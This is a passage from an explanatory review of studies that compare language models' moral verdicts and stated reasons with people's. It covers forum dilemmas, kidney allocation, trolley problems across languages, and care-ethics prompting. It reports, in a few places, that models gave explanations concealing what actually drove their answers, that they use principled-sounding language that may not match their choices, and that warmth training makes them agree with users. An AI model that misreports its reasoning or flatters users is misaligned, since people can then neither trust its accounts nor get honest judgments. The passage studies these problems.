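People judged the original posts, but the models judged the rewrites, so the comparison is fair only if both versions tell the same story. The published version of the paper, from March 2026, adds a check in which one group of people read originals, another read rewrites, and both answered multiple-choice questions about details such as who the narrator was and which action was in dispute. The two groups' answers agreed 86–92% of the time. The rewrites evidently kept the main facts, though these questions wouldn't detect a change of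 tone, which can also affect how harshly people judge someone.

Russo and colleagues gave the dilemmas to ten models from six families, including GPT, Claude and Llama. Of the individual models, GPT-4o-mini, o1 and o3-mini came closest to people, with an average gap of 0.25 between the share of people and the share of the model's answers that found an act acceptable. For example, if 60% of people excused the daughter who put her father in a care home, a gap of 0.25 would mean that the model excused her in either 35% or 85% of its answers. The Claude models had an average gap of 0.28, and the other families had larger gaps. Pooling the answers of all the models gave the smallest gap, 0.22, which rose to 0.24 on 300 further dilemmas.

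The panel could have led without any of its members being more balanced. If one model always excuses the daughter and another always condemns her, pooling their answers gives an even split that neither would produce alone.

To test whether the models were answering for a different population from the forum's, the team told models to reply as forum members, with ages and genders sampled to match those that users had disclosed. The prompted models did no better than the plain Claude models. Either age and gender explain little of the gap, or mentioning them in a prompt isn't enough to reproduce their effect.

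The gap was small when at least 90% of people agreed, and it grew as the consensus level fell. On dilemmas that split people almost evenly, it reached about 0.34 for the GPT models and 0.30 for the panel. Some of this growth is built into the measure. A model that always sided with the majority would have an average gap of about 0.05 where consensus lies between 0.9 and 1.0, and about 0.45 where it lies between 0.5 and 0.6. At 0.34, the GPT models were less one-sided than that. But a model that flipped a coin would have a gap of less than 0.1 on the near-even dilemmas, so they were still much too sure of themselves. (The coin would do terribly on the clear cases.)

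It is harder to tell whether the models were too lenient or too harsh. In Russo and colleagues' preprint of July 2025, the models' default verdict on ambiguous dilemmas was usually "acceptable", but the published version omits this remark. The two versions also contradict each other about the forum's comments, 63% of which are "NTA" in the preprint and "YTA" in the published version. The main results are the same in both versions, and the average gap doesn't depend on which verdict was more common, but a claim that these models flatter people would depend on it.

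### The reasons behind the verdicts

Russo and colleagues also compared rationales. A language model trained to extract values from text found 3,783 different expressions, such as "emotional well-being of your brother", in the comments and the models' answers. The team reduced these to 60 values through automatic clustering followed by human review.

People and models shared nine of their ten most common values, and both cited autonomy most. But autonomy made up 22.3% of the models' mentions and only 5.5% of people's. The top ten values accounted for 81.6% of mentions by models and 35.2% by people. People raised some values more often than models did, including communication, convenience and self-care, all of which could matter to a woman deciding whether to give up her job for her father.

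Part of this difference may arise because each dilemma had about 32 human commenters, who differ in background and in what they notice, whereas a model's 32 answers all come from the same system. One person who commented on every dilemma would probably also return to a few favourite values. The labelling could contribute too, since a model's tidy paragraphs may be easier to sort under a standard heading than sarcastic comments. The finding is still important for anyone who gets advice from a single model, because that advice repeatedly draws on a few values instead of reflecting the views of 32 people.

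*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) makes a second comparison under more controlled conditions. It uses 500 short scenarios from the ETHICS benchmark, 100 from each of the benchmark's five parts. For each scenario, three people gave a verdict and their reasons on a fixed form, and models filled in the same form. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 gave the majority's verdict on 88.9%, 88.7% and 88.3% of the scenarios. Pairs of people gave the same verdict 88.1% of the time.

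The models' figures measure agreement with a majority and the people's measure agreement between individuals, so they don't show that the models did as well as people. If three people give either-or verdicts and pairs of them agree 88.1% of the time, each person sides with the majority about 94% of the time on average. This slightly overstates human agreement, because each person's own vote counts towards the majority. Even so, the models probably did slightly worse than a typical annotator. They were weakest on justice and virtue, averaging 85% on each, and two of the open models scored only 73% on justice.

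The form let Machidon and colleagues compare reasons without using a model to label them. On the commonsense scenarios, anyone who judged an act wrong ticked one or more of ten principles, including harm, honesty, promise-keeping and respect. On the duty scenarios, where somebody offers an excuse for not doing something, they also classified the excuse, for instance as irrelevant or morally wrong. The justice scenarios had their own list.

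| Reasons compared | Two people | A person and a model | Two frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, commonsense scenarios (Jaccard) | 0.420 | 0.350 | 0.687 |
| Principles, duty scenarios (Jaccard) | 0.265 | 0.235 | 0.478 |
| Type of excuse, duty scenarios (share identical) | 0.632 | 0.537 | 0.767 |
| Reason, justice scenarios (share identical) | 0.727 | 0.648 | 0.760 |

The overlap between models' reasons and people's is 0.350, compared with 0.420 between two people. A model shouldn't be expected to agree with people about reasons more than they agree with each other, so the shortfall is 0.07, or about a sixth of the human level. On the other three rows it is between a ninth and a sixth. The middle column pools the three frontier models with four smaller open ones, so it doesn't show how the best models score on their own. The human figures come from only five annotators, all from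 a broadly Central European background, so a difference of 0.07 might have as much to do with those five people as with the models.

The divergence in overall overlap is therefore real but modest, and the paper's title overstates it. The more striking result, in the last column, is that the frontier models agreed with each other about principles far more than people did. This fits the finding that models draw on a narrow range of values.

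Averages can also hide a consistent difference in one area, as they do in the duty scenarios. In one scenario, someone is asked whether they aren't supposed to pay cash at a toll booth, and replies, "No because I stole this car." All the annotators and models rejected the excuse, but two of the three annotators marked it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model marked it as morally wrong. Across the set, "irrelevant" was the annotators' most common choice, at 37.9%, while the frontier models chose "morally wrong" 57.0% of the time. Some of this difference may come from how the models interpreted the form rather than from a different moral judgment, since stealing a car *is* morally wrong.

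Promises are a clearer case. On the duty scenarios, people cited promise-keeping most often, at 26.9% of their selections, while the models cited it much less, choosing harm, respect and justice instead. Suppose the daughter had once promised her father that he would never go into a home. A model that gives little weight to promises might agree with people about the original story but fail to change its verdict when the promise is added. This is a guess, because a stated reason may not be what produced the verdict, and Machidon and colleagues didn't test whether the difference in reasons leads to different verdicts on new cases.

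Models also express a narrow range of values when they interpret fiction. Wu and Piper (2026), in *Lessons Without Borders?*, collected the morals that people drew from stories in 14 pairings of language and culture. GPT-4o and Gemini wrote morals that were close in meaning to people's, and human evaluators preferred the models' versions. But the models' morals varied much less across languages and concentrated on a smaller set of widely shared values.

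### Who should get the kidney

People sometimes can't decide, and a model that matched them would sometimes fail to choose too. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) asked nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. They compared the models' answers with those people had given to the same questions in earlier experiments.

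In the first test, the patients differed in age, drinking and number of dependents. The test presented each of 14 pairs of patients to each model 60 times. People went against the majority's choice 17.31% of the time. The eight models with tabulated results went against their own usual choice less often, from 0.24% of the time for Llama 3.3 70B to 6.19% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

This again compares many people with one model. A person with settled views would also be consistent if they answered the same question 60 times. Dickerson and colleagues reply that when an organisation uses the same model for many cases, the people affected will experience the spread of that model's answers. That is a good reason to care about the spread, but it doesn't show that a model is more rigid than an individual person.

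A second test, which added an option to flip a coin, largely avoids the problem because even one person can decline to choose. People used the option in nearly every scenario, but the models hardly ever did. Of the models, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it most often, though still much less than people. Replacing the coin with "both patients deserve the kidney", "neither patient deserves the kidney", "both patients are too similar" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models.

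Whether a model should copy this hesitation is less clear. In Fetzer's *Who gets the kidney?* (2026), an article for the university's news service, Hadi Hosseini, who led the study, suggests that people may express indecision because they don't want to accept agency. Someone who flips the coin may be avoiding responsibility for a death rather than judging that the patients have equal claims. In that case, a chatbot that reproduced the behavior would not be copying a moral judgment.

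The models also weighed the patients' traits differently from people. In a further experiment, 289 people compared eight types of patient, each young or old, a rare or frequent drinker, and healthy or in remission from skin cancer. People generally put age first, but might still choose an older patient over a younger one who drank frequently and had had cancer. DeepSeek's models chose the younger patient regardless of the other traits. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B always chose the patient who drank less often.

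These rankings are less firm than they appear, because a change in the set-up that had nothing to do with ethics reversed the apparent priorities of two models. The models normally saw their earlier answers as they worked through the list, as human participants remember theirs. When the team removed that history, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku switched from putting drinking first to putting age first.

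The models had the most difficulty with the number of dependents. Other things being equal, people preferred the patient with more dependents. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to prefer the one with fewer, and other models were inconsistent. When the team reversed the order of the two patients, Claude 3.5 Haiku changed its choice in 36% of the pairs, while Gemini 2.5 Pro never changed its choice. Across models, these changes occurred only in pairs that differed in dependents. So several of these models were inconsistent about whether a patient's dependents matter. Care ethics gives this consideration central weight, which makes it a natural target for enrichment.

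Agreement again depended on how contested the case was. When one patient was better placed on every trait, over 90% of people typically chose that patient, and so did the models. When traits conflicted in ways that had divided people in earlier research, most models often chose the patient that most people had not. They gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add, and less to how long a patient had waited.

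### Across languages

*One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 open models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. A 2026 revision added recent models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families. The most useful of the paper's four datasets is UniMoral, which has 194 dilemmas per language. Speakers of each language judged dilemmas written in that language, so the results don't depend on translation.

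The team scored the models with weighted F1. For each verdict, F1 combines how often the model is right when it gives that verdict with the share of the true cases it finds. Weighted F1 averages these scores, giving more weight to more common verdicts. A perfect score is 1.

| Language | Weighted F1 against speakers' majority verdicts |
|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
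| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

The differences are large, but they may not all reflect differences in moral outlook. Guessing at random between two verdicts typically scores about 0.5, so in Hindi the models did worse than guessing. If the right answers were evenly divided, a model that gave the same answer to every question would score 0.33. The Hindi result therefore looks more like a failure to handle the task than a sign of different values. The dilemmas also differ between languages, and the human judges may have disagreed more on some sets than on others, which would lower the best score any model could reach on those sets.

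Farid and colleagues also translated a set of moral questions, written and judged in Chinese, into the other five languages. Models matched the Chinese verdicts best in Russian, with a score of 0.51, and slightly better in English than in Chinese. This suggests that asking in a community's own language doesn't by itself bring out that community's judgments. But the best score is close to guessing, so the ranking of the languages is weak evidence.

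The models' explanations varied less than their verdicts. The team had Llama 3.3 70B label the ethical theories in answers by Qwen3.5-27B, the best performer, and checked a sample of 40 against an expert's labels. Utilitarianism, which judges acts by their effect on overall well-being, was the most prominent theory in every language except Hindi, where reasoning from duties came first. Care ethics was a consistent secondary theme. The values of the people who judged each dilemma seldom predicted the models' choices, and people's concern for care did not predict them in any of the six languages.

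A study of far more languages reached a more reassuring conclusion. Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, turned the Moral Machine's car crashes into 460 short texts and had Google Translate put them into 107 languages. They then measured how often each of 19 models spared humans over pets, more lives over fewer, women over men, the young over the old, the fit over the less fit, and people of high status over those of low status. The misalignment score is the distance between the model's six shares and people's:

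$$MIS = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{6}(p_i^{\text{human}} - p_i^{\text{model}})^2}$$

The distance between a model's preferences and people's can range from 0 to about 2.45. Only three models, all versions of Llama 3 or 3.1, scored below 0.6. A score of 0.6 corresponds to a typical difference of about 25 percentage points on each preference. GPT-4o Mini was the furthest from people, mainly because it chose the same side almost every time. For example, it spared humans over pets in every case, but some people did not.

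Misalignment showed no clear relation to how many people speak a language. Llama 3.1 70B's misalignment was 0.38 in Chinese and 0.37 in Luxembourgish, but 0.58 in English and 0.68 in Spanish. Jin and colleagues take this as evidence against "language inequality", the idea that models align better in widely used languages.

That reading is open to doubt, because a model that barely understood Luxembourgish and chose almost at random would spare each group about half the time. Since people's preferences in the game are mostly moderate, such a model could end up closer to them than one that understood every word and always chose the same side. The score doesn't distinguish a model that shares people's mixed feelings from one that is confused. Both studies could well be right about their own tasks, since models may understand moral questions less well in some languages without the trolley measure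 detecting it.

Two design choices probably also affected the trolley results. Jin and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so each model always gave its most likely answer, and a slight preference could look like a total one. This can't fully explain the results, because the kidney study used a temperature of 1 and still found very consistent answers. Many models also refused to choose between lives, so Jin and colleagues started the answer for them, with words to the effect that the car should save one of the groups. This forces a choice in most cases but removes the option of objecting to the question.

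Matching languages to countries was also a problem because the Moral Machine recorded where its players were but not what languages they spoke. The team therefore averaged over each country's languages, weighting each by its number of speakers.

### Across countries

Researchers can use surveys to compare models directly with national populations. Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*, used 19 questions from the World Values Survey about whether acts such as divorce, bribery or euthanasia are justifiable, with answers from 55 countries. They also used eight moral questions that the Pew Research Center asked in 39 countries in 2013. For open models, they compared the probabilities that each model assigned to opposite endings of a sentence, such as "In Kenya, divorce is right" and "In Kenya, divorce is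 wrong". OpenAI doesn't provide those probabilities for its chat models, so they asked those models to answer with a number between −1 and 1.

| Model | Correlation with World Values Survey | Correlation with Pew |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 9B | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.04 | −0.04 |
| Llama 2 70B | −0.33 | −0.60 |

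Mohammadi and colleagues rightly warn against comparing the OpenAI models directly with the others, because the methods differed. A negative correlation would mean that Llama 2 tends to approve of what people condemn, but it seems more likely that sentence probabilities are a poor guide to what the model would say if asked.

The correlations also don't separate differences between topics from differences between countries. Each one covers every combination of country and topic, and people in most countries condemn bribery more than divorce. A model could get a respectable score by reproducing such shared judgments, without capturing any differences between cultures. A correlation of 0.5 is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4o can tell Kenyan attitudes from Swedish ones. The team also appears to have counted missing answers in the human data as 0 on a scale that starts at 1, which would make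 some countries look stricter than they are.

In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) came closer to testing cultural differences directly. They asked GPT-4o-mini the original survey questions, ten times each, in the languages interviewers had used in each country. The model's answers varied with the language, but they matched the public best in English-speaking and Western European countries. They also differed less between Western and non-Western countries than the populations' own answers did, although the differences within each group did not shrink.

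This flattening varied by topic. On abortion, divorce and homosexuality, the model's answers clustered in the range typical of Western countries. On political violence, they differed more between countries than people's answers do. On tax evasion, bribery and similar acts, the model's answers were close to total condemnation in every language and stricter than the public's nearly everywhere.

The last result may be partly an effect of averaging. Many respondents probably also rate taking a bribe at 1, "never justifiable", and the national average is higher only because others don't. A model that answers 1 could match the most common human answer and still look too strict. The clustering on abortion and divorce is harder to explain this way, because the model's answers there resemble those of one group of countries more than another. Vicario and colleagues tested only one model, from 2024,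 so the pattern may not hold for other models.

### Possible causes of the gap

All of these studies test finished models, which differ in size, training text and later tuning all at once. Size alone is a poor explanation for their different results. In the survey comparison, Gemma with 9 billion parameters correlated positively with both surveys, while Llama 2 with 70 billion correlated negatively. But the two models come from different companies and have different training data, so we can't tell from this comparison what made Gemma better.

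Models may reason similarly across languages because much of their training text is in English. Farid and colleagues searched the public training data of OLMo 2 32B for passages matching its answers. Only about 3% of the words in its English answers were copied from a matching passage. Its answers in Chinese, Hindi and Russian mostly matched sources from the corresponding part of the world, even though the models' reasoning was similar across languages. These findings count against the simplest explanation, that models reason alike because they repeat the same English pages. However, Farid and colleagues acknowledge that shared wording can't show which documents shaped a verdict.

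The models' decisiveness seems to depend little on how randomly they choose words. Dickerson and colleagues repeated the kidney questions at temperatures of 0, 1 and 2, and most models still preferred the same patient in most pairs. Raising the temperature is therefore unlikely to produce human-like disagreement, at least on these questions.

The best clue about the effect of later training comes from Jin and colleagues, who altered four open models to suppress refusals and tested them again. The altered versions were closer to people's preferences. Because each model was compared with its own original version, the result suggests that refusal training causes part of the measured gap, though the alteration may have changed more than refusals. Most of the other comparisons lack such a control. To find out whether care ethics, a cultural framework or more human verdicts would improve agreement,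 researchers need to start with the same model, change only one part of its prompt or training, and test it again on the same cases.

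## Prompting models to reason from care and other ethical theories

Researchers can test an ethical theory as a prompt by giving a model the same cases with and without it and comparing the verdicts. Chakraborty and colleagues did this with 12 open models and found that a prompt built on care ethics raised accuracy barely more than a plain request to reason before answering.

### An early prompt for breaking rules

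*When to Make Exceptions* (Jin, Levine and colleagues, 2022), which predates ChatGPT, introduced a prompt called MoralCoT to help models recognise when people think it is fine to break a rule. "CoT" stands for chain of thought, which means having a model write out its reasoning before it answers. Americans judged 148 short cases about three rules: don't cut in line, don't interfere with other people's property, and don't cannonball into the pool at a particular summer camp. About 88% would let a diabetic who urgently needs sugar skip the queue, but only 5% would let someone do so because their flight leaves in three hours.

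MoralCoT draws on contractualism, the view that moral decisions should rest on what the people affected could agree to. It prompts a model with a series of questions about a case of rule-breaking, adding each answer to the context for the next question. The model first states the rule's purpose, then considers whether breaking the rule in this case is compatible with that purpose and what people stand to gain or lose. Finally, it judges whether, taking all this into account, breaking the rule is OK.

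The prompt raised the weighted F1 of InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, from 54 to 64 out of 100, measured against the majority's verdicts. Most of the gain came from the queue cases, where the score rose from 42 to 62, while the score on the property cases barely changed. The prompt also reduced the share of errors in which the model forbade something most people would allow, from nearly all to about two thirds.

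The prompt did not improve distributional agreement. The average gap between the model's probability of "yes" and the share of people who said yes stayed at 0.38. The simplest baseline, which did not use the content of the cases, had a gap of 0.26. Cross-entropy, a measure that heavily penalises confident mistakes, doubled from 1.6 to 3.2. So although the model agreed with the majority more often, it was probably more confident when it disagreed.

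The prompt also had an advantage that it would lack elsewhere, because its questions are about the same features that the researchers deliberately varied when they wrote the cases: the purpose of the rule, who benefits and who is harmed.

### Thirty-two pairs of values and theories

Chakraborty and colleagues reused the 148 cases alongside three other datasets. They used models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Phi families that date from 2023 to early 2025 and have between 3 and 123 billion parameters.

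They first compared asking models for only a verdict with asking for reasoning and then a verdict, without ethical guidance in either case. They then paired each of four value systems with each of eight ethical theories. The value systems were Schwartz's ten values, Moral Foundations Theory, Hofstede's cultural dimensions (which compare societies on traits such as individualism) and Rokeach's list of 36 personal values. The theories were care ethics, deontology (an ethics of duties), utilitarianism, virtue ethics, rights ethics, contractarianism, ethical pluralism and pragmatic ethics.

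With each of the 32 resulting prompts, the model imagines being the person in the scenario and believing in the value system, and reasons from it to a verdict. It then reasons from the ethical theory, checks whether its first verdict still stands, and gives a final one. The prompt describes the theory in one sentence, which for care ethics mentions empathy, relationships, interconnectedness and responsibility in context.

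They also tried six general strategies that name no value system or theory of the kind above:

- working step by step
- weighing risks, benefits and harms
- considering each stakeholder's perspective
- imagining alternative versions of the case
- tracing its consequences
- reasoning from first principles, which means breaking the case into basic facts, examining how they bear on the question, and building a conclusion from them

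The team ran all 32 pairs and all six strategies on two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-Nemo. Schwartz's values with care ethics scored best among the pairs and first-principles reasoning among the strategies, so they tested those two on all 12 models. A regression then estimated the effect of each prompt:

$$\text{accuracy}_{mdp} = \alpha_m + \delta_d + \beta_p + \varepsilon_{mdp}$$

Here $\alpha_m$ and $\delta_d$ account for differences in model ability and dataset difficulty, $\varepsilon_{mdp}$ is the leftover error, and $\beta_p$ is the gain from prompt $p$ over asking for a verdict alone. The gain was 3.6 percentage points for plain reasoning, 3.7 for Schwartz's values with care ethics, and 7.3 for first-principles reasoning.

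All three gains are statistically significant, but only compared with answering without reasoning. The care prompt scores 0.1 points higher than plain reasoning, so nearly all of its gain comes from asking the model to reason.

The average hides some variation between datasets. This table gives the mean accuracy of the 12 models, in percent, calculated from their published scores.

| Dataset | Verdict only | Plain reasoning | Schwartz's values and care ethics | First principles |
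|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value Kaleidoscope | 68.5 | 72.4 | 73.0 | 73.8 |
| UniMoral (English) | 63.8 | 65.7 | 67.0 | 69.3 |
| Rule-breaking cases | 58.3 | 61.6 | 63.1 | 67.2 |
| ETHICS (duties) | 59.1 | 63.5 | 61.4 | 67.7 |

On UniMoral, ten of the 12 models did better with the care prompt than with plain reasoning. The average improvement was 1.4 points, or about eight of the 582 cases. On the duty scenarios from ETHICS, eight of the 12 did worse. In many of those scenarios, the model has to judge whether somebody has a good excuse for not doing something, and the instruction to think about empathy may make it too ready to accept a poor one. This explanation is a guess, and it doesn't account for the four models that improved.

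The rule-breaking scores are less impressive than they look. In 60.8% of those cases, most people would keep the rule, so always answering "keep the rule" would score 60.8%. With the care prompt, the models got about three more of the 148 cases right than that.

### Whether care ethics earned its place

The care pairing averaged 62.73% on the two models used in the search. Schwartz's values with utilitarianism came second, at 62.40%, and Moral Foundations Theory with deontology third, at 62.33%. The worst of the 32 pairs scored 59.06%. Chakraborty and colleagues report standard deviations of 6.18, 8.37 and 7.39 points for the top three. These mostly reflect differences in difficulty between datasets, so they aren't margins of error for the difference between the pairs. Still, the care pairing led by only 0.3 points, and it was the highest scorer of 32 pairs.

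The 32 scores have a mean of 60.8 and a standard deviation of 0.92, so the care pairing lies 2.1 standard deviations above the mean. The highest of 32 random draws from a bell curve would also be about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean, on average. By this rough calculation, the care pairing scored about as high as the best of 32 equally good prompts would by chance.

Care ethics also does less well without Schwartz's values. Averaged over all four value systems, it scored 61.2%, about the same as utilitarianism and slightly below deontology at 61.6%. Paired with Hofstede's dimensions, it scored 59.9%. The measurements may also not be stable enough for such comparisons. In the later tests, the same care prompt averaged 65.8% on the same two models and four datasets, 3.1 points higher than in the search. That difference is almost as large as the range from the best pair to the worst.

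The gain from first-principles reasoning is more likely to be real, since it was compared with only five alternatives and beat plain reasoning on every dataset. However, the prompt printed in the paper's appendix includes the correct answer and an instruction to justify it. The models probably didn't receive that version, because Llama 3.2 3B scored only 56% on Value Kaleidoscope with the first-principles prompt, which would be strange if the prompt had contained the answer. The printed text is also nearly identical to one used later for training, so a copying error seems likely. If so, the exact wording of the prompt that produced the study's best result is unknown.

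Some of the paper's broader claims also go further than its data. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that prompt structure is central from a regression that explains 92% of the variance. But the regression also includes the models and datasets, which account for nearly five times as much variation in the published scores as the prompts do. They say in one place that smaller models benefit most and in another that larger ones do, but the scores show no clear pattern. First-principles reasoning added 11.0 points for OLMo 7B and 4.4 for OLMo 32B, but 4.9 for Llama 3.2 3B and 8.1 for Llama 3.3 70B.

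Unlike many newer models, none of these was trained to reason at length before answering. Newer models may already reason without the plain reasoning prompt, so the 3.6 points shouldn't be expected to carry over to them.

### Whose answers the models matched

Accuracy here means giving the answer recorded in the dataset, and the four datasets record different things.

Value Kaleidoscope supplies 18,387 of the 22,653 test cases, though each dataset counts equally in the regression. It pairs an act with a value and asks whether the value supports or opposes the act. GPT-4 produced the answers and human annotators validated them, so a high score partly measures agreement with GPT-4. The score also doesn't measure moral judgment directly. In a case about the daughter who put her father in a care home, the value might be "duty to parents", and the answer would presumably be "opposes". Someone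 who thought she had done nothing wrong could give the same answer.

UniMoral comes closer to individual people's verdicts than ETHICS, which records answers on which crowd workers agreed, or the rule-breaking cases, which record the majority verdicts of Americans. Each UniMoral test case pairs a dilemma with one person's short self-description, such as being a people pleaser who enjoys claywork, and the model has to predict what that person chose.

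Chakraborty and colleagues used only the English part of UniMoral, so their results give little evidence about whether care ethics helps a model agree with people in China or Mongolia. They also counted one of two possible answers as correct in every case, so they didn't measure distributional agreement, which MoralCoT had failed to improve.

### A verdict corrected and a verdict spoiled

In one of the paper's examples, Llama 3.1 8B was asked whether the "right to work" supports or opposes rejecting a job offer at the last minute. The recorded answer is "support". With plain reasoning, the model answered "oppose" on the grounds that, despite the freedom to choose one's employment, withdrawing so late breaches an implied contract with the employer.

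When prompted with Schwartz's values and care ethics, the model changed its answer to "support". It cited self-direction and achievement in the Schwartz part of its reasoning. In the care part, it mentioned concern for colleagues and the hiring team, which would seem to count *against* backing out, so it is not obvious that care ethics helped much to correct the answer. Its original answer may also have been a reasonable reply to a different question, whether it is right to let an employer down. With first-principles reasoning, the model reached "support" more directly, by noting that the value concerns freedom of employment, not timing.

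Care ethics led Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, away from the recorded answer in one case. The act is pulling a lever to divert a trolley away from a group of people, which kills one person. The value is "preservation of life", and the recorded answer is again "support". Reasoning from Schwartz's values, the model first chose "support" because diverting the trolley benefits the majority. It then applied care ethics, focused on the dying person's loved ones, and changed its final answer to "oppose".

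A better reasoner might not have made this mistake. The model's account of the case was confused, and at one point it wrote that diverting the trolley would save only one person. After further training on a larger model's reasoning, it applied care ethics to the same case and chose "support", arguing that the many people saved have families too. Both arguments appeal to relationships, but care ethics, at least as the prompt describes it, doesn't settle whose relationships should count for more.

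In *Ethical Reasoning over Moral Alignment*, Rao, Khandelwal and colleagues (2023) define an ethical policy as a ranking of moral principles, which can be more or less specific. For example, "loyalty over objective impartiality" is abstract, "loyalty towards a friend over professional impartiality" is more specific, and a policy can go further still by naming the friend and the professional norm. When a policy is too abstract to resolve a dilemma, they think the model should say so. They tested whether GPT models' answers followed from the policy in the prompt and found that GPT-4's almost always did. They did not test whether people would agree with those answers.

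The care prompt is less specific than even the most abstract of these policies, because it doesn't rank anything. A model told to put the father's wishes before his daughter's career would probably condemn her. A model told to value empathy and relationships could condemn her or not, since she might look after him badly at home or visit him devotedly in the care home. This may be why the care prompt had so little consistent effect.

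The paper's other examples are harder to use. Chakraborty and colleagues present two cases about scientists as failures of the structured prompts, but the printed answers match the recorded ones. In five of the six answers to the care prompt in the main case studies, the second step appeals to deontology, pluralism or consequences instead of care. Either the models did not follow the instruction to reason from care ethics or the examples come from other prompts.

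### Teaching a small model to reason

Long prompts are slow and expensive to run, and small models follow them less reliably. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore tried distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from a larger "teacher". Their student was Llama 3.2 3B, and its teachers were Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large, which has 123 billion parameters.

The teacher received a case together with the correct answer and wrote reasoning that led to it, using either Schwartz's values with care ethics or first principles. The team filtered these explanations for quality and fine-tuned the student to reproduce them one token at a time. The main part of the training objective is

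$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}} = -\sum_{t}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the case, $y_t$ is the next token of the teacher's text, $y_{<t}$ is the text before it, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the student assigns to that token. The sum falls as the student becomes better at predicting what the teacher wrote. The team added a second term, with half the weight, for how well the student's reasoning matched the teacher's in meaning. Otherwise the student might learn the teacher's phrasing without following its argument.

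The student trained on 40,000 examples from Value Kaleidoscope, 882 from UniMoral and 18,164 from ETHICS. Its accuracy rose on all three test sets, with the largest gains from first-principles reasoning. On Value Kaleidoscope, it got better at recognising both support and opposition, whereas prompting it to reason from first principles had improved its recognition of opposition but made its recognition of support somewhat worse. Before distillation, it answered that the value of well-being opposes removing a tumor, and afterwards it answered that well-being supports it.

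It is less clear that learning to reason produced these gains. Every explanation the student saw ended in the correct answer, because the researchers had given that answer to the teacher. A student trained on the same cases and answers without the explanations might have improved just as much, but Chakraborty and colleagues didn't test this. They also tested the student on new cases from the datasets it had trained on, where the answers came from the same sources as those in training. A gain on a dataset not used in training would have been better evidence of a general skill.

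### Whether the stated reasoning drives the verdict

Haidt thinks people settle on a moral verdict early and then find arguments for it. If a model does the same, an ethical theory in the prompt may change its arguments but not its verdict.

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, looked for signs of this in 13 models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek R1. They posed six classic dilemmas, such as whether a man may steal a drug to save his dying wife, using three kinds of prompt: a direct question, a request for step-by-step reasoning, and an instruction to answer as a moral philosopher. Other language models then sorted the answers into Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to reasoning from universal principles.

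The models' answers fell into the top two stages 86% of the time, compared with roughly 20% for human adults. The average stage rose from 5.20 with the direct question to 5.48 with step-by-step reasoning and 5.61 with the philosopher prompt, but the differences weren't statistically significant. There were too few models to rule out a modest effect, but the results suggest that these models use principled-sounding language by default, leaving little room for a prompt to make them sound more principled.

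The models' reasoning and their choices were clearly related. Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.61. But some models often justified their choices with arguments that Kasat and colleagues classed at a higher stage than the choices themselves. This mismatch was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B Thinking, two models trained to reason at length.

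Kasat and colleagues call the pattern "moral ventriloquism" because, in their view, training has taught the models the language of mature moral reasoning without the reasoning itself. They acknowledge that their data can't prove this. The evidence for a mismatch also depends on assigning a stage to each *choice*, which fits Kohlberg's theory poorly because he scored people on their reasons, and people at any stage might favor or oppose stealing the drug. In addition, human raters haven't checked the stages that the language models assigned.

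Even a perfect match between a model's stated reasons and its choices wouldn't show which produced the other. To find out, researchers have to change one thing and see what effect it has. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged example questions so that the correct option was always "(A)". Models then tended to choose "(A)" on the next question too, but they gave other reasons in their explanations and left out the pattern that had affected their answers.

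The prompting experiments provide some evidence on the other side. Chakraborty and colleagues changed only the prompt, and models gave the recorded answer at a different rate when asked for reasons before the verdict. The type of reasoning also affected accuracy. On the duty scenarios, switching from plain reasoning to the care prompt raised Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy by 7.1 points and lowered Qwen 2.5 14B's by 7.9 points. The care prompt therefore changed verdicts, though the changes largely cancelled out across models and datasets.

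A model's reasoning can also improve its verdicts without being sound. Jin and colleagues checked InstructGPT's answers to the intermediate questions in MoralCoT. Its answers about the purpose of the rule had an F1 score of 37, below the 42 for random guessing, but its final verdicts still improved. Perhaps the questions helped by drawing the model's attention to the relevant features of the case, even when it answered them wrongly.

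Editing the model's reasoning would be a more direct test. Researchers could let a model reason about the daughter, add or remove a sentence about her father's loneliness, and then ask for the verdict. If the verdict rarely changed, the model's talk of care would have little effect on it. Neither Chakraborty and colleagues nor Kasat and colleagues tried this.

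## Adding emotion and personal relationships

Care-ethics prompts tell a model to think about feelings and relationships, but they don't change the case. Researchers have also added a feeling or a relationship to the case, and trained models to reply more warmly. These changes clearly affect models' answers, but none of the experiments shows that they bring moral judgments closer to people's. Warmth training may well move them further away, because it makes models more likely to agree with whatever the user believes.

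### Inserting a feeling into a case

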